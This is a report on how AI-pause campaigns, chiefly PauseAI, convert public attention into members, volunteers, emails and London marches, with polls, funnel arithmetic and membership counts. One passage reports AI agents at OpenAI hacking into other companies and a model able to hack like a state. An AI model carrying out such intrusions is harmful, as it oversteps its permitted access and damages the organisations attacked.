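# How campaigns for an AI pause turn public attention into members, activists and donations

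## The demand for an AI pause and how a campaign funnel is measured

An AI pause is a halt to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. Supporters usually propose it as an international treaty. A handful of small organisations campaign publicly for one through street protests, online videos, petitions and letters to lawmakers. It is hard to say how many of the people who notice these campaigns go on to do anything for them, partly because the groups publish most of the figures themselves and do not all count the same thing.

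In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, written for the international campaign group PauseAI, da Rui and Fournes describe the goal as a worldwide ban on training the most capable systems, with ways to verify compliance and a permanent body to enforce it. As worded, the ban would not take an existing chatbot offline or stop work on a program that only reads X-rays.

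Campaigners want a pause because of existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control over the future. AI companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and da Rui and Fournes argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system. A pause would allow more time to learn how. They want a treaty because if one company or country stopped alone, the others would continue, and they concede that pausing unilaterally is "no long-term answer".

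It is unclear whether anyone can get such a treaty. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report for the Associated Press that President Trump has resisted a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage, but that even leaders of AI companies have called for one so that regulation can catch up. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a major reason no one tries to stop the race is the belief that nobody can. Fatalism may help to keep the race going, but so do rivalry between states and a great deal of money, which don't disappear when people become more hopeful. Da Rui and Fournes argue more convincingly that voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety law, whether or not a pause ever comes.

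The groups that matter most here are these:

- PauseAI has national chapters in more than 15 countries.
- PauseAI US is a separate organisation, with its own leadership and approach.
- ControlAI briefs politicians and drafts policy.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also develops proposals for governing the most advanced AI.
- Team Human asks the public to sign a pledge.
- Humans in Control works through local groups in the United States.

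Da Rui and Fournes argue that groups with a policy proposal need public support because a politician can agree with them and still have no reason to act. Acting uses up political capital, they say, and her constituents write to her about other things. Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI's position at the group's Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement gets the attention of those in power through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A million views of a video may add something to the numbers, but they add very little to the commitment.

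### Agreement and priority

Campaigns for an AI pause appear to have many potential supporters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The poll was conducted on September 24–28, 2026, and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said it was developing too slowly.

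Many Americans also worry about the most extreme outcome. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked AI agents acting on their own, which is the loss of control that da Rui and Fournes write about. Concern about AI ending humanity has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

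Support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is asked. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress described to likely voters a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules and would ban superintelligence outright. More than two-thirds agreed with it, as Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans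 wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the people who support a pause in the first two polls would probably accept something less if it were offered.

People may also hold a view without ranking it high enough to act on it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but respondents could give every item on the list that rating. Protecting workers scored about as high, and most adults also rated economic growth and environmental harm as highly important. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported for Gallup on October 29 that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in the election. Wiblin (2026) accepts the point from the campaigners' side in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Large majorities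 already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, Wiblin writes, but "it isn't yet extremely important to them".

So a poll gives the size of the pool and says almost nothing about how many people will come out of it.

### The arithmetic of a funnel

A funnel is the series of steps from first hearing of a campaign to acting for it or giving money, with fewer people at each step. In PauseAI's own version the steps run from hearing about the group to joining a team of volunteers. The share of people at one step who take the next is the conversion rate. Multiplying the rates together gives the result:

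people at the last step = people reached × (rate 1 × rate 2 × … × last rate)

Suppose a hypothetical campaign's video gets 1,000,000 views, and assume for now that each view is a different person. If 1% of viewers click the link below the video, that is 10,000 people. If 10% of them leave their contact details, the campaign has 1,000 sign-ups. If 5% of those sign-ups become volunteers, people who do recurring unpaid work for the group, the campaign gains 50 volunteers, or one for every 20,000 views.

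Cost per sign-up is total spending divided by the number of sign-ups it produced. If the hypothetical campaign spent $10,000, each sign-up cost $10 and each volunteer $200. The table shows what happens when one rate doubles and everything else stays the same.

| Change | Sign-ups | Volunteers | Cost per sign-up | Cost per volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | $10 | $200 |
| Click rate from 1% to 2% | 2,000 | 100 | $5 | $100 |
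| Sign-up rate from 10% to 20% | 2,000 | 100 | $5 | $100 |
| Volunteering rate from 5% to 10% | 1,000 | 100 | $10 | $100 |
| All three doubled | 4,000 | 400 | $2.50 | $25 |

Doubling any one of the three rates doubles the number of volunteers, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight. But a campaign that judges itself by cost per sign-up would see no gain from doubling its volunteering rate, even though that halves its cost per volunteer.

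In practice, changing one rate also tends to change the others. A more alarming title might double the clicks but attract people who are half as likely to sign up, leaving the campaign with the same 50 volunteers. If the $10,000 covers the adverts but not the salary of whoever made the video, the cost per sign-up will look lower than it is.

### Where the counts go wrong

A video's view count can overstate how many people watched it, because someone who watches three times can add three views, and someone who scrolls past while it plays automatically may add one. Email gives a better count of people. M+R, an agency that works for non-profits, counts "unique clicks" in its 2026 *Benchmarks Study*, so a subscriber who clicks every link in a message ten times still counts once. Campaigns that quote total views usually haven't removed repeats in this way.

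Counts of messages to lawmakers, at the other end of the funnel, have the same problem because one person can send many. An American who writes to one representative and two senators sends three messages, and someone who fills in a form every month can send dozens. The non-profits in M+R's data generated 0.14 advocacy actions per email subscriber in 2025. For a politician counting constituents, it matters that this could mean either 14 of every 100 subscribers acting once or one of them acting 14 times.

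A mailing list's size doesn't show how many people are joining it, because subscribers also leave. In M+R's data, about 4% of the subscribers at the start of 2025 became unreachable during the year because messages bounced, and 12% unsubscribed, yet the typical list still grew by 5%. At roughly those rates, a list that starts the year with 100,000 subscribers and loses 16,000 needs about 21,000 new ones to finish at 105,000, or 1,750 a month. Dividing the final total by twelve would give 8,750 a month, five times the true figure.

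It is also hard to tell what led someone to sign up. Suppose a person sees a video on Monday, hears a radio interview on Wednesday and types the group's name into a search engine on Friday. The website's records will probably list the search engine as the source. The campaign may credit the video, because sign-ups rose in the week it came out, and neither is obviously right. A video can get too little credit when viewers come back later by another route, and too much when people would have signed up anyway. M+R calls attribution a core challenge for advertising. Its participants mostly rely on figures from the platforms, such as views and clicks, and specialised studies of an advert's effect were the least common method. Asking new members how they heard of the group helps a little. Showing the advert in some randomly chosen towns and not in others would help far more, because the difference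 in sign-ups between the two sets of towns would give an estimate of how many the advert added.

A conversion rate is hard to interpret without knowing which group it is a share of. M+R found that 1.6% of all visitors to a non-profit's website gave money, compared with 11% of desktop users who had already reached the main donation page. Both are conversion rates for giving on a website, but the second is about seven times the first.

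### Ordinary rates for non-profits

The 2026 edition of M+R's study covers 180 non-profits, including the American Red Cross, Greenpeace Canada and the American Civil Liberties Union. Its averages are medians, so a few exceptional campaigns don't inflate them. The figures below are for 2025.

| Step | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Website visitors who give | 1.6% |
| Recipients of an advocacy email who take the action it asks for | 1.4% |
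| Recipients of a fundraising email who give | 0.05% |
| People who act on an advocacy email and then give on the next page | 0.34% |
| Recipients of an advocacy text message who take the action | 2.6% |
| Recipients of a fundraising text message who give | 0.17% |
| Advertising cost per new contact | $2.81 |
| New online donors who give again the next year | 24% |

For a list of 100,000 people, one advocacy email would bring about 1,400 actions, and about five of those people would go on to give money straight afterwards. A fundraising email to the same list would bring about 50 gifts. The gap between acting and giving is enormous, then, and the call to action, meaning the specific request a message makes, decides which of the two a campaign gets. (M+R warns that it calculates each median separately, so chains of this kind give only a general sense of what to expect.)

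The cost of a new contact varies even more. It was $3.64 on Meta's platforms and $86 for display adverts, while fixed-price vendors such as Care2 and other smaller channels averaged $1.59. M+R adds that a supporter who cost more to reach may be a more valuable donor.

The 2026 study doesn't report the share of website visitors who join a mailing list, which matters a good deal to pause campaigns. In an older edition, M+R (2018) found that 1.0% of visitors joined an email list in 2017 and 1.1% donated. The agency changes the study's participants and some of its methods every year and tells readers not to compare editions, so the 1.0% figure is a rough guide at best.

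These numbers are a fair but imperfect comparison for a young campaign. Most of the participants are established, well-known charities, and 2025 was an unusual year in which online revenue rose by 15% as supporters responded to cuts in American federal funding. A larger limitation is that M+R's advocacy rates cover only online actions, such as signing a petition or emailing a decision-maker. They exclude phone calls and attendance at events, which organisations track inconsistently. M+R therefore provides no benchmark here for marching or for the weekly work of running a local group.

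### Who takes the harder steps

The better evidence on those steps comes from sociology, and most of it is older than the web. PauseAI says in its guide to growing the movement that movements "mostly grow through face-to-face, personal interactions", and the research largely supports this.

In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson combined figures from earlier case studies with their own research, including Snow's fieldwork among American followers of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement. In nearly every movement, most members had joined through somebody they already knew. The clearest exception was Hare Krishna, which recruited mainly from strangers in public places. The three sociologists' explanation was that Hare Krishna expected members to cut their outside ties, so they had few friends left to bring. They also argued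 that knowing a member was not enough by itself, and that people with fewer competing commitments were freer to follow a friend in.

The study covers only people who joined, so it cannot show how many others had a friend in the movement and did not join. It establishes the usual route into the movement but gives no conversion rate.

Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) examines recruitment to the Freedom Summer project, which took volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi in the summer of 1964 to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and Klansmen murdered three civil-rights workers just as it began. McAdam found the original application forms and compared 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew before the project started. About a quarter dropped out at the last step of the funnel.

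The applicants as a whole strongly supported the cause, so conviction did not distinguish those who went from those who did not. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil-rights work before, and had stronger and more numerous ties to other people who were going. This comparison is much better evidence than a list of members, because everyone in it had already agreed to go. But the study is observational, and people with many activist friends may differ in other ways that the forms did not record. Spending the summer of 1964 in Mississippi also involved far more commitment and risk than joining a Saturday march, so personal ties may matter less where the risk is small.

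Both studies take a person's existing friendships as given. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Hahrie Han studied what a group can do to develop activists itself. She compared local chapters of two national associations in the United States, one concerned with the environment and one with health, pairing chapters that worked in similar communities but had very different levels of activism. In some of the less active chapters, a few dedicated people did nearly everything. The most active chapters combined mobilising with organising. Mobilising means getting many people to take one action, often once, by asking widely and making the action easy. Organising means training people to take responsibility and recruit others, by giving them real jobs, having them work alongside other volunteers and talking with them afterwards about how it went.

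Han chose chapters she already knew had succeeded or failed, and organising would be easier for a chapter with unusually capable volunteers, so their ability may be partly a cause of the organising rather than a result of it. Even so, the difference matters for the 5% in the invented campaign above. Money can double the number of views in a week, but raising the share of sign-ups who volunteer takes hours of somebody's attention for each new person, and a group with 50 volunteers has a limited number of hours.

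## PauseAI: from hearing about the group to volunteering

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as a server on Discord, an online chat service. Only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. The group recruited its first members online and held weekly calls. Volunteers then started groups in their own countries, often alone, by handing out flyers or writing to policymakers. Da Rui and Fournes write that most of these volunteers were new to organising, and that some early groups folded because one or two people got busy or moved away.

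PauseAI later raised enough money to hire two contractors, who helped put on its first training conference, PauseCon, in 2025. Dozens of volunteers learned about lobbying and organising there, and some went on to train others. Chapters in Britain, France, Germany, Czechia and Australia kept growing, and new ones started in Romania and Spain.

In December 2025, a small paid team led by Fournes replaced PauseAI's leadership group of about twenty. Fournes had volunteered for PauseAI for two years, mostly building the French chapter. PauseAI has become a federation of more than 15 national groups. Each group runs its own work but accepts shared positions and a code of conduct, and the central team can withdraw a group's right to use the PauseAI name.

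### The six steps

PauseAI describes a six-step "member journey" in its guide to growing the movement. It gives no figures for how many people take each step, so any account of where they drop out is partly guesswork.

People first hear about PauseAI through newspaper articles, podcasts, social media or search engines. The group relies mostly on media coverage it doesn't pay for, although Google also gives it a grant of $10,000 a month for adverts. PauseAI almost certainly loses more potential volunteers at this stage than at any other, because most people who read about a protest won't remember the group's name and look it up later.

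The next step is a visit to the website. PauseAI designs every page to inform visitors and then steer them towards joining, but it doesn't publish visitor numbers. M+R's older figure for non-profits is that 1.0% of visitors join an email list. At that rate, 200 sign-ups a month would take 20,000 visitors. PauseAI's rate might be lower, because it asks for more than an email address, or higher, because many of its visitors have gone looking for it.

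Visitors who want to join fill in a form saying where they live and how they can help. PauseAI then invites them to its Discord server, where volunteers do most of their work together. Signing up takes a few minutes and doesn't commit them to anything.

A team of volunteers then contacts each new member by email or Discord message and tries to match them with a vacancy. The earlier steps need only a website, but from this one on, each newcomer takes up somebody's time. People can drop out because they lose interest, because nobody wrote back, or because no vacancy suited them.

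To become a volunteer, the new member has to find a team, commit to giving time, and sign an agreement. Volunteers can then appear on the website and get a PauseAI email address. The guide lists joining a team as the sixth and last step, but a newcomer needs a team before formally becoming a volunteer, so the last two steps are effectively one.

In a comment under da Rui and Fournes's article, a software developer described how he became a PauseAI volunteer. He started worrying about AI in 2025 after listening to a lot of podcasts. In January 2026 he came across a video of a talk from the first PauseCon, joined the Discord server and went to some online meetings. In February he travelled to the second PauseCon, in Brussels, where he first met people in person who shared his concern. He quit his job and has volunteered full time since March.

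He had listened to other people's programmes for months before he saw the video, and he was working full-time about two months after it. PauseAI might record the video as what recruited him, but he gives much of the credit to the conference, which fits the research on recruitment through personal contact. His case is unusual because very few people can give up a salary.

### What the membership figures can show

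The word "member" can mean several things at PauseAI. In the guide it means anyone who has filled in the form. On Discord it means anyone who has joined the server, including people who haven't looked at it for a year. PauseAI France also has paying members.

The figures for Discord members and volunteers come from PauseAI's roadmap, an undated list of achievements and plans. The roadmap must be older than mid-2026, because it lists hiring an organising director as a plan, and the group had one by then. The Australian newsletter figure comes from the progress log of PauseAI Australia (2026), and the other figures come from da Rui and Fournes.

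| What PauseAI counted | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Discord server | more than 2,000 | undated, before mid-2026 |
| Volunteers | more than 100 | undated, before mid-2026 |
| Applications to volunteer | about 200 a month | mid-2026 |
| Paying members of PauseAI France | more than 100 | mid-2026 |
| People at PauseCon Brussels | about 80 | February 2026 |
| Newsletter subscribers of PauseAI Australia | 70 | January 2026 |

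The counts of 2,000 Discord members and 100 volunteers may cover different groups of people, so they can't establish that 5% of members become volunteers. The Discord count may include people who joined in 2023 and later stopped taking part, while the volunteer count may include only those active when somebody wrote the list. Some people who fill in the form never join Discord. Measuring the conversion rate would require following one group, such as everyone who applied in March, and counting how many were volunteering by June.

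The 200 applications PauseAI receives each month are about twice the number of volunteers on the roadmap. If even one applicant in ten stayed, PauseAI would gain 240 volunteers a year. So either the volunteer count is badly out of date or most applicants never become volunteers, and quite possibly both. Da Rui and Fournes write of "thousands of supporters and volunteers", a figure that combines the two groups.

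PauseAI Australia does report enough to calculate one conversion rate. In November 2025 it ran a stall at SouthFest, where 34 people stopped to talk for more than a minute and two of them (5.9%) submitted selfies for PauseAI's photo petition. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 19%. The chapter didn't count people who walked past, and submitting a selfie in support of a demand is harder than signing a form. Still, only five people in Australia took part in the photo petition that month, so an afternoon of conversations may have produced two of the five.

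The chapter's other counts are harder to connect. A petition it supported on the Australian parliament's website collected 168 signatures in 30 days in September 2025. Four months later, the chapter's newsletter had 70 subscribers, but nobody has said how many of them had signed the petition.

PauseAI's guide, its roadmap and da Rui and Fournes's article also don't compare a video's views, or website visits after a news story, with the sign-ups or donations that followed. They therefore don't show what share of the people reached sign up, which is the most important figure for judging PauseAI's publicity.

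### Activoice and the first participation counts

Until recently PauseAI didn't know how many people took part in its campaigns. Its volunteers had written to politicians from early on, but from their own email accounts, so the group couldn't track the messages. It has since introduced Activoice, an online tool that lets supporters send their representatives a personalised email in under a minute. Each chapter supplies its own list of politicians. According to da Rui and Fournes, the first Activoice campaign produced PauseAI's "first actual participation numbers".

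Activoice saves a great deal of effort. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalls spending about six hours on a first cold email to a politician. But Da Rui and Fournes argue that a letter impresses a representative because the constituent took the time to work out whom to write to and what to say, and Activoice does much of that work for the sender. A thousand one-minute emails are good evidence that many people support the campaign but rather weak evidence of their commitment, though politicians may not be able to tell these emails from ones that took more effort.

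PauseAI's first federation-wide campaign concerned the AI Impact Summit, a meeting of world leaders in India on February 16–20, 2026. Campaigners feared that safety would disappear from the agenda. On its campaign page, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email policymakers, and told them each would take about a minute. Twelve chapters took part. Da Rui and Fournes report thousands of petition signatures and thousands of emails to representatives across fourteen countries, but don't give exact totals.

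On February 12, with a few days to go, PauseAI Global announced in *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) that the petition had passed 1,000 signatures across several countries. PauseAI Australia counted 70 signatures and 70 emails to policymakers as its contribution to the campaign.

Some people may have sent several emails and others may have emailed without signing, so the equal Australian totals don't show that everyone who signed also sent an email.

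PauseAI's February 12 update thanked the roughly 1,000 people who had signed a petition and asked them to email their country's policymakers as well. If they had responded at the 1.4% rate that M+R found typical for advocacy emails, about 14 of them would have written, though people who had signed a petition days earlier would probably respond at a higher rate. PauseAI could quite easily have counted the people who followed the update's link and used the email tool, but it hasn't published such a number.

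Few people appear to have signed up for the events around these email campaigns. The page for PauseAI Australia's online launch listed six people as going, and the page for a workshop in Canberra, PauseAI's *India Impact Summit*, listed one. Three people had registered for PauseAI UK's *Guided email blitz session*, a lunchtime call to help people use the chapter's new campaign tool. More may have signed up before the events began. But if the final numbers were similar, nearly all the emails came from people acting alone, without meeting anyone from PauseAI.

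The second federation-wide campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", was under way in mid-2026. It starts with people's worries about employment and tries to lead them to concern about catastrophic risk. Da Rui and Fournes cite the French chapter as the best example of how to run it. The chapter ran a public survey that the newspaper *Le Monde* shared with its readers, published an opinion piece in the weekly *Le Nouvel Obs*, held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and brought in six partner organisations. It collected more than seventy testimonies, and supporters used Activoice to send an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers.

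That is a lot of activity for a small organisation, but the evidence on how people went from hearing about PauseAI to volunteering has the same gaps as in the India campaign. The figure of 1,000 emails doesn't show how many people wrote, and it is an estimate even though the chapter used a tool that was supposed to provide counts. It is also unclear how many *Le Monde* readers saw the survey, or how many people who emailed later joined. PauseAI France started ten new local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026, but it was also running campaigns around the municipal elections and the G7 summit, so the new groups can't all be attributed to the jobs campaign.

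In mid-2026, PauseAI was setting up a new database to log its contacts with people and their responses. This would let it follow individuals from a first email to joining a team, which it couldn't do before.

### Surges after news about AI

PauseAI expects much of its growth to come in bursts. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. In such a moment, an event brings far more people into a movement than it normally attracts. They argue that only a movement that already has the staff, tools and local groups can make use of it. The British chapter relies even more on events. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, from June 2026, it expects progress in AI to be the main driver of its growth and leaves mass communication largely to other organisations.

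In the spring of 2026, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could hack as well as a state could, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). PauseAI had just built the first version of a rapid-response system, which it used only once up to mid-2026, to send out a broadcast about Mythos when the model came out. Many volunteers commented that the broadcast had helped them understand the issue and explain it to people they knew.

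Those comments come from people who had already joined. They suggest that PauseAI can brief its volunteers quickly, which is useful if the volunteers then talk to their friends. Da Rui and Fournes don't say whether more people visited the website, filled in the form or gave money in the weeks after Mythos. The figure of 200 applications a month is an average with no monthly breakdown, so there could have been a spike in the spring that it doesn't show.

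A larger wave of attention followed in late summer. AI agents at OpenAI had hacked into other companies in July, and in August it emerged that the incidents were much worse than the company's first announcements implied. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. The newsletter post *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* (Quoth the Raven, 2026) dates his warning to September 8.

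About a week into the excitement, Fournes published a post titled "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything.", aimed above all at people who already worked in AI safety. It described an explosion of interest in the field and urged people to act within days by contacting journalists and politicians, preferably as volunteers for an existing group, going to protests with friends and family, and speaking out on social media.

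In October, the British magazine *Huck* profiled one of the volunteers who responded, Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold to campaign. According to the profile, *The people fighting back against an AI future*, she helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation and had already handed out leaflets, run media campaigns and given talks. She was committed well before September, so her story shows how an existing volunteer used the moment, but not how many new people it brought in.

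None of these accounts includes a number for that. The mid-2026 average would be a reasonable baseline. If 600 people had applied in September, PauseAI could have attributed the 400 above that average to the month's events, then checked in December how many were still active. The second check matters more because people who join in a week of alarming headlines may have fewer ties to the group than those who come through a friend, and research on Freedom Summer gives some reason to expect more of them to drop out.

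A surge also puts the most strain on the part of the funnel that PauseAI can't automate, which is volunteers contacting newcomers. If they could contact 200 people a month and 600 applied, the last applicants wouldn't hear back until the third month. By then the news coverage would have faded, and many applicants would probably have lost interest. The September post said, "We are capacity constrained and need your help."

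### The case that capacity is the limit

Da Rui and Fournes had made the same argument at length in mid-2026. They say that concern about AI is already widespread and that PauseAI is limited by its ability to absorb and train people. Newcomers arrive faster than the federation as a whole can take them in, although some chapters can cope. Da Rui and Fournes attribute the problem to a lack of money. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years and was appealing for more funding.

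This is plausible given the number of applicants. If a volunteer spends an hour on each of 200 applicants a month, reading the form, talking to the person and finding a team, that takes 200 hours, more than a full-time job. If the applicants were spread evenly over 15 national groups, each group would get about 13. A chapter with paid staff could handle that, but one run by two people after work might not. The applicants are surely spread unevenly, which would explain why some chapters cope and others don't.

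PauseAI has its organisers train more organisers. A chapter leader's main job is to teach the people around her to do the work and to help the best of them become leaders too. Da Rui and Fournes trace this approach to Ella Baker in the American civil-rights movement. In Germany, for example, a full-time volunteer plans a new local group's first event with local people, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. The group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter makes sure the group can continue if its leader leaves.

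PauseAI Australia does something similar for people writing to politicians. It shares sample emails and compares the replies, and an experienced volunteer can accompany a newcomer to their first meeting. The co-founder who had spent six hours on an email had little of this help at a first meeting and came out "confused and demoralised". Experiences like that make people give up, so the support may keep some volunteers from leaving.

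Growth of this kind can compound, but only if people stay. In symbols:

organisers after six months = organisers now × (s + t)

Here s is the share of organisers who stay for the six months, and t is the average number of new organisers each one trains in that time. The group grows only when s and t add up to more than 1. If 80% of the organisers in a hypothetical group of 100 stay, and the 100 train an average of 0.5 new ones each, the group grows to 130 in six months and 169 after a year. If 60% stay and the average is 0.3, it shrinks to 90 and then 81. Da Rui and Fournes say that people trained in this way tend to stay because they get clearly defined work of their own, but the two give no figures for s or t.

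Their best evidence comes from PauseCon Brussels. Within weeks of the conference, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium, organised the largest AI safety events in Czechia that year and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore lawsuits over governments' neglect of AI risk. PauseAI Germany also gained another full-time organiser. This is impressive for a conference of about eighty people. But anyone who travels to another country for an activist conference is already very committed, and some of them might have done these things anyway.

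There are also reasons to doubt that capacity is the main limit. Da Rui and Fournes make the argument in an appeal for funds, where having more willing people than the group can handle is a much better pitch than needing money to find out whether people are interested. The event pages with one, three or six people registered don't suggest that demand exceeds capacity. PauseAI may have plenty of applicants worldwide but too few in any one city to fill a room, in which case extra trainers would help less than extra publicity.

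A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, suggested another explanation, that people might agree with PauseAI's aim but not want to associate themselves with the group. Surveys show that people want to slow AI down, and a statement from the Future of Life Institute attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes replied that PauseAI has low reach rather than a bad reputation, noting that the institute spent $17 million in 2024. He conceded that some prominent people, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, keep their distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position.

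Fournes also thinks that comparing signatures misses PauseAI's purpose. He calls statements and newsletters the "visible/top layer" and says PauseAI is trying to develop people who take responsibility for the issue and persuade those around them. This fairly describes the difference between mobilising and organising, but it would be more persuasive with a count of such people, since outsiders can at least check claims about signatures.

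PauseAI could test the capacity argument with its own records. If the argument is right, many applicants wait a long time or never hear back, and a chapter that hires an organiser should gain volunteers even when its applications don't rise. If applicants hear back within days and still don't join a team, the problem is what PauseAI offers them or how interested they were to begin with.

Others in the field also think that groups like this lack money. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a November survey of these organisations, Gates (2026) argues that they have received far too little compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded Humans in Control and so speaks partly as a campaigner. Gates also notes that turning money into results takes time. This is a problem for any plan that depends on surges of attention, because a donation made in the week of a scandal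 can't train an organiser in time to greet the people who apply that week.

### What joiners care about

Some of the people who join PauseAI have different priorities from the group's. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's article, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in the risk of extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI, such as data centres.

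This is one organiser's impression of one small chapter, and nobody has surveyed the members, so it doesn't show that half of the 200 monthly applicants care little about extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives the opposite impression. The British chapter believes that its focus on the risks of future AI naturally attracts people who worry about them. Both impressions could be right for their own countries.

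But a high share of joiners with other concerns would hardly be surprising. PauseAI's guide tells organisers to let people join even if their opinions differ, and the jobs campaign is designed to appeal to people whose first worry is employment. If that campaign works as intended, the share should rise, at least at first. There are also no figures on how many of these joiners later come to share PauseAI's own concern.

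A volunteer's reason for joining makes little difference for some purposes. A politician who receives 500 emails asking for a pause doesn't know which of the senders fear for their jobs. The reason matters more for how PauseAI hopes to spread its message. Da Rui and Fournes expect volunteers to make the case about extinction to their friends. They cite the sociologist Damon Centola, who found that people adopt a costly or controversial position after hearing it repeatedly from several people they trust, and seldom because of one broadcast. But a volunteer who joined because of a nearby data centre will probably talk to her friends about that rather than extinction.

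Da Rui and Fournes list such drift among the ways the movement could fail, along with a reputation for being against technology in general. Their main protections are the shared positions that every chapter accepts and the power to take back the name. The Australian director describes a lighter method. When someone raises another subject, such as data centres, the chapter sticks to the facts and brings the conversation back to extinction, which it also keeps at the core of its message to politicians and journalists.

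These rules govern what PauseAI says in public, though it doesn't always follow them. One person who joined the London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's own speaker hadn't mentioned extinction. The rules have less effect on what volunteers believe, or on how long someone who came for another reason will stay. PauseAI could learn more about both by asking on its form what worries people most, then comparing the answers with who is still volunteering six months later.

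## The London marches: from registrations to people in the street

PauseAI UK, the federation's British chapter, recruits protesters partly through conferences and talks. Its director, Joseph Miller, finds it much easier to sign people up for these than for a protest. So the chapter schedules a talk and a protest close together and asks everyone who registers for the talk to register for the protest at the same time. Its local groups also advertise the protests in their own cities and help people travel to them.

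*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended the first British protest in 2023, Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart. They set up a table outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. That October, the announcement *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* listed Parliament Square in London among seven protest locations in six countries. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another advocacy group, publicised a PauseAI protest on November 1 at Bletchley Park, where governments were about to hold a summit on AI safety. Until mid-2025, the British chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

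In June 2025 about 60 volunteers from around the world came to London for the first PauseCon, which included a protest outside DeepMind. More than 100 people registered for the protest. The chapter planned to combine a conference and a protest again in the second half of 2026, with a bigger conference in London and a protest at least twice the size of its largest so far, the February march through King's Cross.

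### The King's Cross march

PauseAI UK organised that march, on February 28, 2026, with several other groups. The most important was Pull the Plug, which campaigns on harms that AI already causes. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025. On its *About Us* page, the group says it is not anti-AI and asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI.

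The marchers walked from OpenAI's office past those of Meta and Google DeepMind. On its registration page, PauseAI demanded something well short of a treaty. It wanted the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", meaning that they would pause if all their competitors did so at the same time and independent auditors verified it. PauseAI counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as having already agreed.

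Many of the marchers came because of concerns other than extinction. Transformer's report from the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, describes people worried about data centres and their water use, and a group of picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had dominated AI headlines that week, but the marchers the reporter asked about it hadn't been following it. This is quite good evidence that the invitation had reached people who don't read about AI policy.

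Estimates of the crowd vary widely. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers. Transformer gave 300 as the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an indoor assembly afterwards. A volunteer who took part wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) of marching with "thousands". The first three figures are compatible, because people come and go during a march and the peak is therefore lower than the day's total. No other evidence supports "thousands". Miller regards even the 300 as highly uncertain, since the crowd was too big for anyone to see all of it at once.

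### How many of those who registered came

On February 5, about three weeks before the march, PauseAI's event page listed 92 people as going. The final count was 227, so roughly 60% of the registrations came in the last three weeks. An organiser judging by the early count would have expected a much smaller march.

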